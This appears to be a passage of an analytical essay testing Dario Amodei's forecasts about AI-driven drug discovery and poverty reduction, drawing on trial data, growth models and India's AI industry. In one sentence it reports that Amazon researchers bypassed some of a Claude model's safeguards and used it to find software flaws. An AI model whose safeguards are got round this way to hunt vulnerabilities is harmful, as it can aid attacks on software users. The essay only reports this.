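The best-known test case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not stop it. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*.

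*Nature Medicine* published the results of the drug's phase 2a trial in 2025. Researchers assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in those on placebo. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the drug works, because each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients and the margins of error overlapped.

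Promising results from a small trial may not hold up in larger ones, as happened with ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for the same disease. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, it appeared to halt the decline in lung capacity. Patients on the drug gained an average of 8 milliliters, while those on placebo lost 87. Its makers then ran two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients and stopped both early. The drug had no benefit, and slightly more patients died on it than on placebo.

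Insilico began rentosertib's phase 3 trial in mid-2026, the trade magazine RT reported. AI had shortened discovery, from target to candidate molecule, to about 18 months. The company announced the molecule in early 2021 and then took more than five years to reach phase 3.

Even a drug that succeeds in trials may fall well short of a cure. Nerandomilast, a drug found by conventional means, passed its phase 3 trial in the same disease in 2025. It reduced the loss of lung capacity by 69 milliliters compared with placebo, and it took 1,177 patients to show this, according to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025).

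No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Some earlier candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 and another in phase 2a.

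China has approved Mprosevir, a drug developed with the help of AI to treat mild to moderate COVID-19, according to People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026). The drug comes from Westlake University and its partners. Chemists first screened a library of 49 billion compounds with a laboratory method that attaches a DNA barcode to each one. An AI model then narrowed the more than 100 remaining candidates to nine within days, and six of those worked well in tests.

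The approval is conditional. "AI-assisted" is a fair description, since it was mostly a laboratory method that narrowed down the candidates. Huang Jing, one of the scientists behind the drug, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that AI clearly saves money but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole. Companies often use it for a single early step, such as improving a known molecule for a known target.

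AI has produced good drug candidates but has not yet cured a previously incurable disease. These candidates come from older, specialized systems, because anything the models of 2026 designed would barely have reached human trials. Their progress is a fair test of how long the later stages of development take, but we can learn little from it about what a country of geniuses could invent.

### Whether strong drugs pass quickly

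Amodei anticipated the objection that trials take years, arguing in 2024 that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large study to determine whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, he wrote, "it goes much faster". He cited the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months and in his view should arguably have taken about two.

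The statistics partly support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect by the usual standard, each group in a trial needs about

16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients, where *σ* is the variation between patients and *δ* is the average effect. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Had nerandomilast worked four times as well, a trial with about 75 people might have been enough, instead of 1,177. But those 75 would still have had to take it for a year to show how much lung capacity they lost over a year. A stronger drug makes a trial smaller more reliably than it makes it shorter.

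Testing for side effects also requires a minimum number of people. Researchers must see no cases of a harmful reaction in about 3,000 people to be 95 percent confident that it affects no more than one person in 1,000. That number is the same however well the drug works. Doctors can accept more uncertainty about side effects for dying patients than for healthy people who take a pill to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

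The COVID-19 vaccines arrived quickly for several reasons besides their effectiveness. The disease was spreading so fast that 170 people in Pfizer's trial caught it within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Governments ordered doses before the results were in, companies overlapped stages they usually run in sequence, and scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. Americans also began getting the vaccines in December 2020 under emergency authorization, eight months before the first full approval.

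Mprosevir is a useful comparison because it treats the same disease. Its team formed in March 2020 and took only six months to go from copying the target protein to choosing a molecule, according to Chao News (2026). The team then spent two years trying to improve the molecule, but the original turned out to be the best. Discovery through the end of trials took three and a half years, and approval came more than six years after the team formed. Pfizer's pill Paxlovid, which attacks the same viral protein, had emergency authorization by the end of 2021, and the emergency and Pfizer's resources contributed far more to that speed than AI did.

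The COVID example generalizes to treatments that have a large effect within weeks, especially for common diseases. These could include a new antibiotic or a drug that shrinks tumors rapidly. The example generalizes poorly to slow diseases such as Alzheimer's, which begins to damage the brain long before symptoms appear. If people had to take a preventive drug at 55 to avoid dementia at 75, even a perfect drug could take two decades to prove effective. The fastest way to show that it works would be with a blood test or scan that regulators accepted in place of waiting to see who develops dementia.

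By June 2026 Amodei was giving the problem more weight. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload" it. Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI methods once they work. Models could replace some tests on several animal species by predicting how the body handles a drug, which doses to try and whether it is toxic. Synthetic control arms, which use existing patient data, could reduce how many people need to receive a placebo. He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval and more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

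Surrogate endpoints would save the most time in slow diseases, but they also carry the most risk. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients was contradictory. Its maker, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024. The other reforms look safer but would mostly reduce the cost of trials and the number of patients they need. The FDA had embraced AI, but *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its plans uncertain.

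### A drug found in one day

Suppose an AI system finds a promising molecule on 1 January 2027. The table adds up the time each stage would take before American patients could buy the drug. The phase lengths are the FDA's, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, with "several months" counted as six. The first row is a rough estimate, and the last uses the FDA's usual targets for priority and standard reviews.

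| Stage | Faster | Slower | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 12 months | 24 months | Varies |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | 6 months | 6 months | 70% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | 6 months | 24 months | 33% |
| Phase 3: comparison with placebo or existing treatment, 300 to 3,000 patients | 12 months | 48 months | 25–30% |
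| FDA review | 8 months | 12 months | Most |
| Total | 44 months | 114 months | About 6% of those entering phase 1 |

The drug would reach patients between September 2030 and July 2036, even with no gaps between the stages. If finding the molecule would otherwise have taken four years and the remaining stages take seven and a half, the figure Amodei gives as typical, finding it instantly would cut the total by about a third, from 11.5 years to 7.5.

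Companies can test many drugs at once, so Amodei's forecast can hold even if some drugs are slow. But it requires researchers to learn from failures and try again. He assumes "a few tries" at about a year per drug from start to finish. At seven and a half years per drug, only one complete attempt fits into his ten-year window.

The outlook is somewhat better than that, because researchers often learn from phase 2 whether the idea was right. They get that result after 24 months in the faster case and 54 in the slower one, which allows two to five rounds in ten years. Five rounds might be enough for a disease with a well-understood cause, but two would probably be too few for Alzheimer's, whose causes scientists still do not understand.

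Testing more drugs at once also takes more volunteers. If 1,000 AI-designed drugs entered phase 1 and passed at the usual rates, about 230 would reach phase 3, where they would need between 69,000 and 690,000 patients in total. Better drugs would each need fewer patients, but more of them would reach phase 3.

### Signs to look for by 2030

The number of new drugs approved in 2030 will be weak evidence for or against the forecast, because researchers will have found nearly all of those drugs by 2026, before powerful AI existed. Earlier stages of drug development will be more informative.

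The most useful figure is the share of AI-designed drugs that pass phase 2, where most bad ideas fail. At the usual rate of one in three, about ten of 30 such drugs would pass. Eighteen or more would be very hard to explain by luck and would suggest that AI had become better at predicting what works in people. If companies send many more drugs into trials and two-thirds still fail at phase 2, AI will have made drug candidates cheaper to produce without speeding up medical progress much.

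A panel of biologists could also test Amodei's first step directly by listing the new tools from 2028 and 2029 that they consider as important as CRISPR or genome sequencing. His baseline is about one a year, so two tools would match the usual rate, while 20 would be close to his prediction. The panel should meet again a few years later, since scientists often recognize such tools late.

A good sign for trials would be a drug for a slow disease, such as lung fibrosis or Alzheimer's, going from first human dose to full approval in under three years because its effect was unmistakable. One such approval would show that the COVID vaccines were not a special case. A cancer death rate still falling by about 2 percent a year in 2030 would not count against Amodei, because even an excellent drug approved in 2029 would have reached few patients by then.

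All of this assumes that powerful AI arrives by about 2027. If models in 2030 still fall short of Amodei's definition, disappointing results in medicine would not test the forecast.

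## Whether it could lift billions out of poverty

Amodei's promise to "lift billions out of poverty" depends on what happens outside the data center even more than his promise about disease does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he was less confident in AI's ability to reduce inequality and raise economic growth than in its ability to invent new technologies. His reasons were that economies are very complex and that people and governments constrain them in many ways.

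The promise also depends on where one draws the poverty line. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, which the World Bank calls extreme poverty, so nobody could lift billions of people over that line. But nearly half the world lives on less than $8.30 a day, the line the Bank uses for upper-middle-income countries, and "billions" makes sense with a line of about that height. (The Bank adjusts both lines for differences in prices between countries.)

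### The dream scenario

Amodei was most optimistic about health. He guessed that in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, perhaps half of the health benefits it produces would reach even the poorest countries. He thought a good goal would be for the developing world to be at least substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

Amodei's main reason is that centrally planned campaigns have eradicated diseases before. Smallpox disappeared in the 1970s, and polio and Guinea worm disease are nearly gone. AI could plan such campaigns better, improve the delivery of supplies and make health charities more effective. New treatments could also be easier to distribute. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a one-dose vaccine would save a lot of work. Releasing mosquitoes altered so they can't carry the disease might not require reaching patients.

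Polio also shows where planning stops helping. Vaccination cut cases by more than 99 percent between 1988 and 2000. Health workers have spent the quarter century since trying to eliminate the rest, but fighting and distrust still keep them from reaching some children in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The history of HIV treatment is a useful check on Amodei's guess of one half. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996. Ten years later, about 28 percent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them, and reaching even that share took cheap copies from Indian manufacturers and billions of dollars from donors. His guess would require new treatments to spread nearly twice as far in the same time. AI can plan better routes for vaccine deliveries, but someone still has to pay for them, and donors have become less reliable. The United States closed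 its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025.

Amodei described "a dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies would grow 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, made with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from the spread of new technologies, including medicines, cheaper energy, transport drones and better building materials. He cited as precedents the East Asian economies that grew about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and cell phones, which spread across Africa without charity.

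He wrote that this scenario would not happen by default and that corruption and poverty make each other worse. He thought that any plan would have to cope with weak institutions, that governments might not want an AI's advice, and that automation could make it harder for countries without much industry to develop. He also worried about an "opt-out problem", in which the people who would benefit most from AI refuse to use it. Overall, he was "hopeful, though not confident" about growth.

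In New Delhi, Amodei again expressed the hope that AI could lift billions out of poverty, which Outlook Business quoted in full, but he did not mention corruption, weak institutions or his lower confidence in this outcome.

### Checking the 20 percent

Amodei wrote that growth of 20 percent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years, and much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level. If the population grows at a rate *n*, income per person after *t* years is

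starting income × (1.20 ÷ (1 + *n*))^*t*

The table starts from Amodei's figure of $2,000 for sub-Saharan Africa and the World Bank's 2024 figure of about $2,700 for India. The last column allows for population growth of 2.5 percent a year in Africa and 0.9 percent in India.

| | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 10 years, with population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,400 | $9,700 |
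| India | $2,700 | $6,700 | $16,700 | $15,300 |

China's income per person was about $13,300 in 2024. Africa would come near that only after the full ten years, and only if one ignores population growth. India would pass China's 2024 level in a little over nine years.

The claim about reaching the American level is less accurate. Amodei put American income at $75,000 per person, and a country growing 20 percent a year reaches that in ten years only if it starts at about $12,100, not far below the World Bank's high-income threshold of roughly $14,000. A few countries, such as Mexico and Turkey, start high enough, but India, Indonesia, Egypt and most others do not. India would need 19 years of growth at 20 percent, or ten years at about 40 percent.

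No large country has sustained 20 percent annual growth for a decade. Equatorial Guinea grew even faster for several years after it began to export oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor because a small elite took most of the oil money.

The 10 percent from better decisions is the weaker half of the scenario. Economists have been recommending versions of the policies behind East Asia's growth to other governments for decades. Bad policy can come from self-interest rather than a lack of good advice, as when a minister protects a relative's import monopoly. AI might still help an honest government that has too few trained officials, a common problem in poor countries.

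But lifting billions out of poverty doesn't require 20 percent growth. Take someone who lives on $3 a day in a country whose population grows 2.5 percent a year, and suppose that household incomes rise as fast as output per person. The time it takes that person to reach $8.30 is

ln(8.30 ÷ 3) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.025)

years, where *g* is the growth rate of the economy.

| Annual growth of the economy | Years from $3 to $8.30 a day |
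|---|---|
| 4% | 70 |
| 6% | 30 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 20% | 6 |

Sub-Saharan Africa's economy has recently grown about 4 percent a year. An extra two percentage points would lift this person out of poverty 40 years sooner, while going from 10 to 20 percent would save only eight years. If AI added just a few points of growth in the poorest countries and the gains reached ordinary households, it would achieve much of what Amodei promised, though more slowly.

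### Trials with patients, students and shopkeepers

Researchers have tested earlier AI models in several poorer countries, with mixed results. The largest recent trial took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. At clinics like Penda's, patients often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and may have no senior colleague to ask. The quality of care matters as much as access. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

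Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes and warn of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reported on an officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the defect on any other day. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at Penda, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

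Fewer errors should make patients healthier, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they did. In 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of cases with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

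One reason is that very few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Under the rule of thumb for the size of drug trials, a trial would need about 75,000 patients in each group to show a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reported that detecting modest gains in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients.

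Another reason is that officers often did not act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent of them safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only about 20 percent of the warnings and ignored 23 percent. The panel thought the officers' decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but they were no better at prescribing antibiotics or treating high blood pressure.

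Agweyu and colleagues, however, put the cost of running the model at only four cents per patient, and their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, each failure avoided costs about $8, not counting training and computers. Few health programs are such good value, so it would be worth paying for a trial large enough to settle whether the tool reduces failures.

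A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a clearer result. For six weeks in mid-2024, secondary school students in Benin City practiced English after school with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than students who had not won a place in the program. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, a large gain for six weeks. However, the other students received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher.

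Business advice was less successful. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a 2023 trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, including farmers, food sellers and car wash owners. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI before.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that, on average, the AI adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while owners who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. Advice that sounds sensible may still harm a particular business, and the more successful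 owners were apparently better at spotting such advice. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce poverty, because the struggling owners needed the help most.

Farmers may be easier to help because they often need a single fact. In a trial across 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, researchers gave farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more on their crops. The forecast did not come from AI, but the trial shows that farmers will act on a forecast they trust, and the AI weather models that Pichai praised at the summit can supply such forecasts cheaply.

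All the models in these trials are far weaker than those of December 2026. Better models should help most where the advice was poor. A current model might ask the owner of a struggling car wash about costs and customers before suggesting anything, and check back a week later. At Penda the advice was already good, so a better model would help little unless the officers also changed how they used it.

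### Why poor countries could fall behind

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues that AI would first widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic funder, and the essay is by someone who makes its economic growth grants. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. The Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries, but the ratio is now about 25.

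The argument uses a standard model of automation:

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

In a simple growth model, total output depends on machinery, labor, and the share of tasks that machines do. As AI improves, that share rises and the economy grows faster. Poor countries follow the same path a fixed number of years later. While growth in rich countries is speeding up, this fixed delay leads to a growing gap in income, just as the distance between two cyclists grows when the leader reaches a downhill stretch first.

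Employers automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, so low wages delay automation. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. The delay is

*D* = *h* × log₂(*c*)

where *h* is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve and *c* is how many times less favorable the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poorer country. If machine costs halve every three years, the delay between Seattle and Lilongwe is 3 × log₂(65,000 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 15 years. It would be longer if electricity and loans cost more in Malawi, as they usually do in poor countries.

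Coefficient Giving's central scenario assumes a ten-year delay and covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. In the model, AI still eventually makes everyone much richer, so the gap between countries can widen while billions of people leave poverty.

The size of these effects depends on strong assumptions. In the model, a fully automated economy grows 18 percent a year, and robots take over most physical work as well as office work. If robots could not do most physical jobs, poor countries could specialize in them, and the author concedes that the main point would then matter much less. The International Monetary Fund's scenario of high AI adoption in sub-Saharan Africa, which the essay cites, adds only about 4 percent to the region's output over ten years.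 That is 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, compared with about 16 percentage points in Amodei's dream scenario.

Economists who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries found that new ones now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, with a delay of about six years for the internet, which supports Amodei's example of cell phones. But they also found a widening gap in how much countries use a technology once it has arrived. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, even though a phone costs far less than an automated factory.

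The delay might be permanent. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving essay, pointed out that most poor countries never fully caught up after earlier industrial revolutions. The few that did started by selling goods made with cheap labor and invested what they earned. If machines make those goods more cheaply than any worker can, countries can no longer start that way. In a December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, the United Nations Development Programme similarly warned of a growing divide between countries.

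Amodei has addressed this objection. When Patel asked him how poor countries could grow once cheap labor was no longer an advantage, he said that philanthropy should play some role but that he would prefer new industries there, such as data centers and AI-driven drug companies in Africa. He went further in New Delhi, where, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026), he said that the benefits of AI are greater in the Global South than anywhere else, and that India's technical skill and eagerness to adopt AI give it great potential for growth.

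Amodei has a point about the size of the opportunity, since a second opinion is more useful to a clinic with no doctor than to a hospital with fifty. But the benefits could still take a long time to reach people, especially in the poorest countries, which have little of India's technical expertise.

### Jobs and data centers in India

India is a good place to test Amodei's idea of building AI industries in poorer countries, because it already has a large software industry and is building data centers very quickly. Its nearly six million information technology workers make up about 1 percent of the country's workforce but produce roughly 7 percent of its output. They mainly write and maintain software for foreign companies, and current AI models do much of this work well.

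Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these companies, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, though it blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. It has since agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees. The effect on jobs depends on how much demand for software grows. If AI doubles each engineer's output, companies need 25 percent fewer engineers if customers buy 50 percent more software, but 50 percent more engineers if customers buy three times as much.

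Software engineers are not poor by Indian standards, but their spending supports builders, drivers and cooks who often are. For many families, a first job in the industry has also been a way into the middle class, and Amodei expects AI to hit entry-level office jobs hard. The industry could also benefit from AI by installing it for customers around the world. Indian engineers cost less, which Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 analysis of India's AI plans, describes as one of India's main strengths.

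Rhodium Group is less impressed with the data centers. Companies have promised to invest more than $300 billion over the past year, partly because India offers a 20-year tax holiday, and the country's operating capacity should at least triple in three years. But Indian customers leave much of the existing capacity unused, even at subsidized prices, so the new centers will mainly serve customers abroad. State governments have justified offering cheap land and power by promising jobs that the centers can't provide.

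Reuters' *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back* (2026) describes a campaign against an Amazon data center near Mumbai by residents who fear it will strain their power and water supplies. Amazon says it will not use water for cooling or draw on the power that homes use. One resident, an engineer called Tushar Shetty, bought a 21st-floor apartment overlooking greenery, and five months later it overlooked the construction site.

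If a data center in India mostly serves foreign customers, it does little more for Indians than one in Virginia would. India gains some construction work, some technical jobs and perhaps more influence in negotiations. Most of the benefit of AI comes from using it, so a good connection at a school or clinic may matter more than a nearby data center. Language is another obstacle because India has 22 official languages besides English, more than twice as many as Anthropic's language project covers.

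### Who may use it

In June 2026, people outside the United States found out how quickly they could lose access to the strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, which was 2:51 a.m. on Saturday in New Delhi.

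Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including one from China, and said they could find the same flaws.

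The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the German broadcaster DW also reported, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, returned first to a group of American organizations. According to DW, OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The interruption was short, and the order concerned cybersecurity rather than economic competition. It would hardly have affected a clinic in Nairobi, because a tool like AI Consult can run on an older model. But a finance ministry that relied on an AI adviser for half of its country's growth would be in a much weaker position if another government could cut off access to it overnight. Rhodium Group expects India to demand reliable access to the best models as a condition of siding with the United States on technology. India could also turn to Chinese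 models, which it finds attractive for its own AI development.

Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that the order did not follow a transparent and fair process. Such a process would make sudden interruptions less common, but it would not give India or Kenya a vote, because American law would still determine who could use an American model. Amodei's own plan to share chips among democracies and withhold them from their adversaries also makes access depend on which side a country takes.

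### Sharing the gains

Amodei's main proposal for people who lose out is higher taxes. According to Fortune (2026), he favors a progressive tax system, possibly with a tax on the very large profits he expects AI companies to make. He tells billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

This could work well in the country that collects the tax. But if most of the profits go to American companies, most of the tax revenue will go to the American government, and a programmer in Bengaluru or a garment worker in Ethiopia will have no claim on it. India can tax sales and data centers on its territory, though it has just given the data centers a 20-year tax holiday.

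Rich countries could choose to share the money. If the 800 million people in extreme poverty are on average $1 a day below the line, which is probably about right, filling that gap would cost around $290 billion a year, and less at market exchange rates because prices are lower in poor countries. Finding the right people and paying them safely would add to the cost. If powerful AI made rich countries as wealthy as Amodei expects, they could easily afford this, even if poor countries did not grow at all. But their voters would have to be willing, and they may be worried about their own jobs. Raising nearly half the world to $8.30 a day would cost far more, so most of that increase would have to come from growth.

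### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct measure of poverty is the share of people living on less than $3 or $8.30 a day, as recorded in household surveys. GDP figures arrive sooner, but they include profits that never reach poor households. Governments would need to run the surveys more often. India published no national survey of household spending for the years between 2011–12 and 2022–23, and a gap of that length could cover the entire period of Amodei's forecast. If powerful AI arrives, household incomes in the poorest countries should start to rise several percentage points a year faster within about five years. An improvement of 0.4 points a year, as in the IMF's scenario, would be hard to distinguish from the effects of good harvests or higher copper prices.

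Researchers can estimate the delay between countries much earlier. Each year, they could measure what share of the work AI does in the United States, India and Kenya in a few industries that exist everywhere, such as banking, trucking and clothing. If Indian companies match America's 2027 level by 2030, the delay is three years and rapid catching up is plausible. If they take until 2037, the delay is ten years, which is Coefficient Giving's central guess.

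Rising export revenue in India's software industry would support Amodei's optimism if employment, especially of new graduates, held steady. If revenue rises but hiring collapses, the industry will have become more productive while giving fewer people a way into the middle class.

In health and education, the most useful step would be to repeat the earlier trials with current models. A trial the size of Penda's is too small to show whether good advice makes people healthier, but a network of clinics that saw 150,000 patients could find out, and could also test ways of getting officers to follow the advice. Pratham could run a trial in education as it brings its Claude-based practice tool to more schools. It could choose those schools by lottery from a longer list and give the remaining schools the same amount of extra practice without AI. It could then measure what Claude itself adds within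 a single school year.
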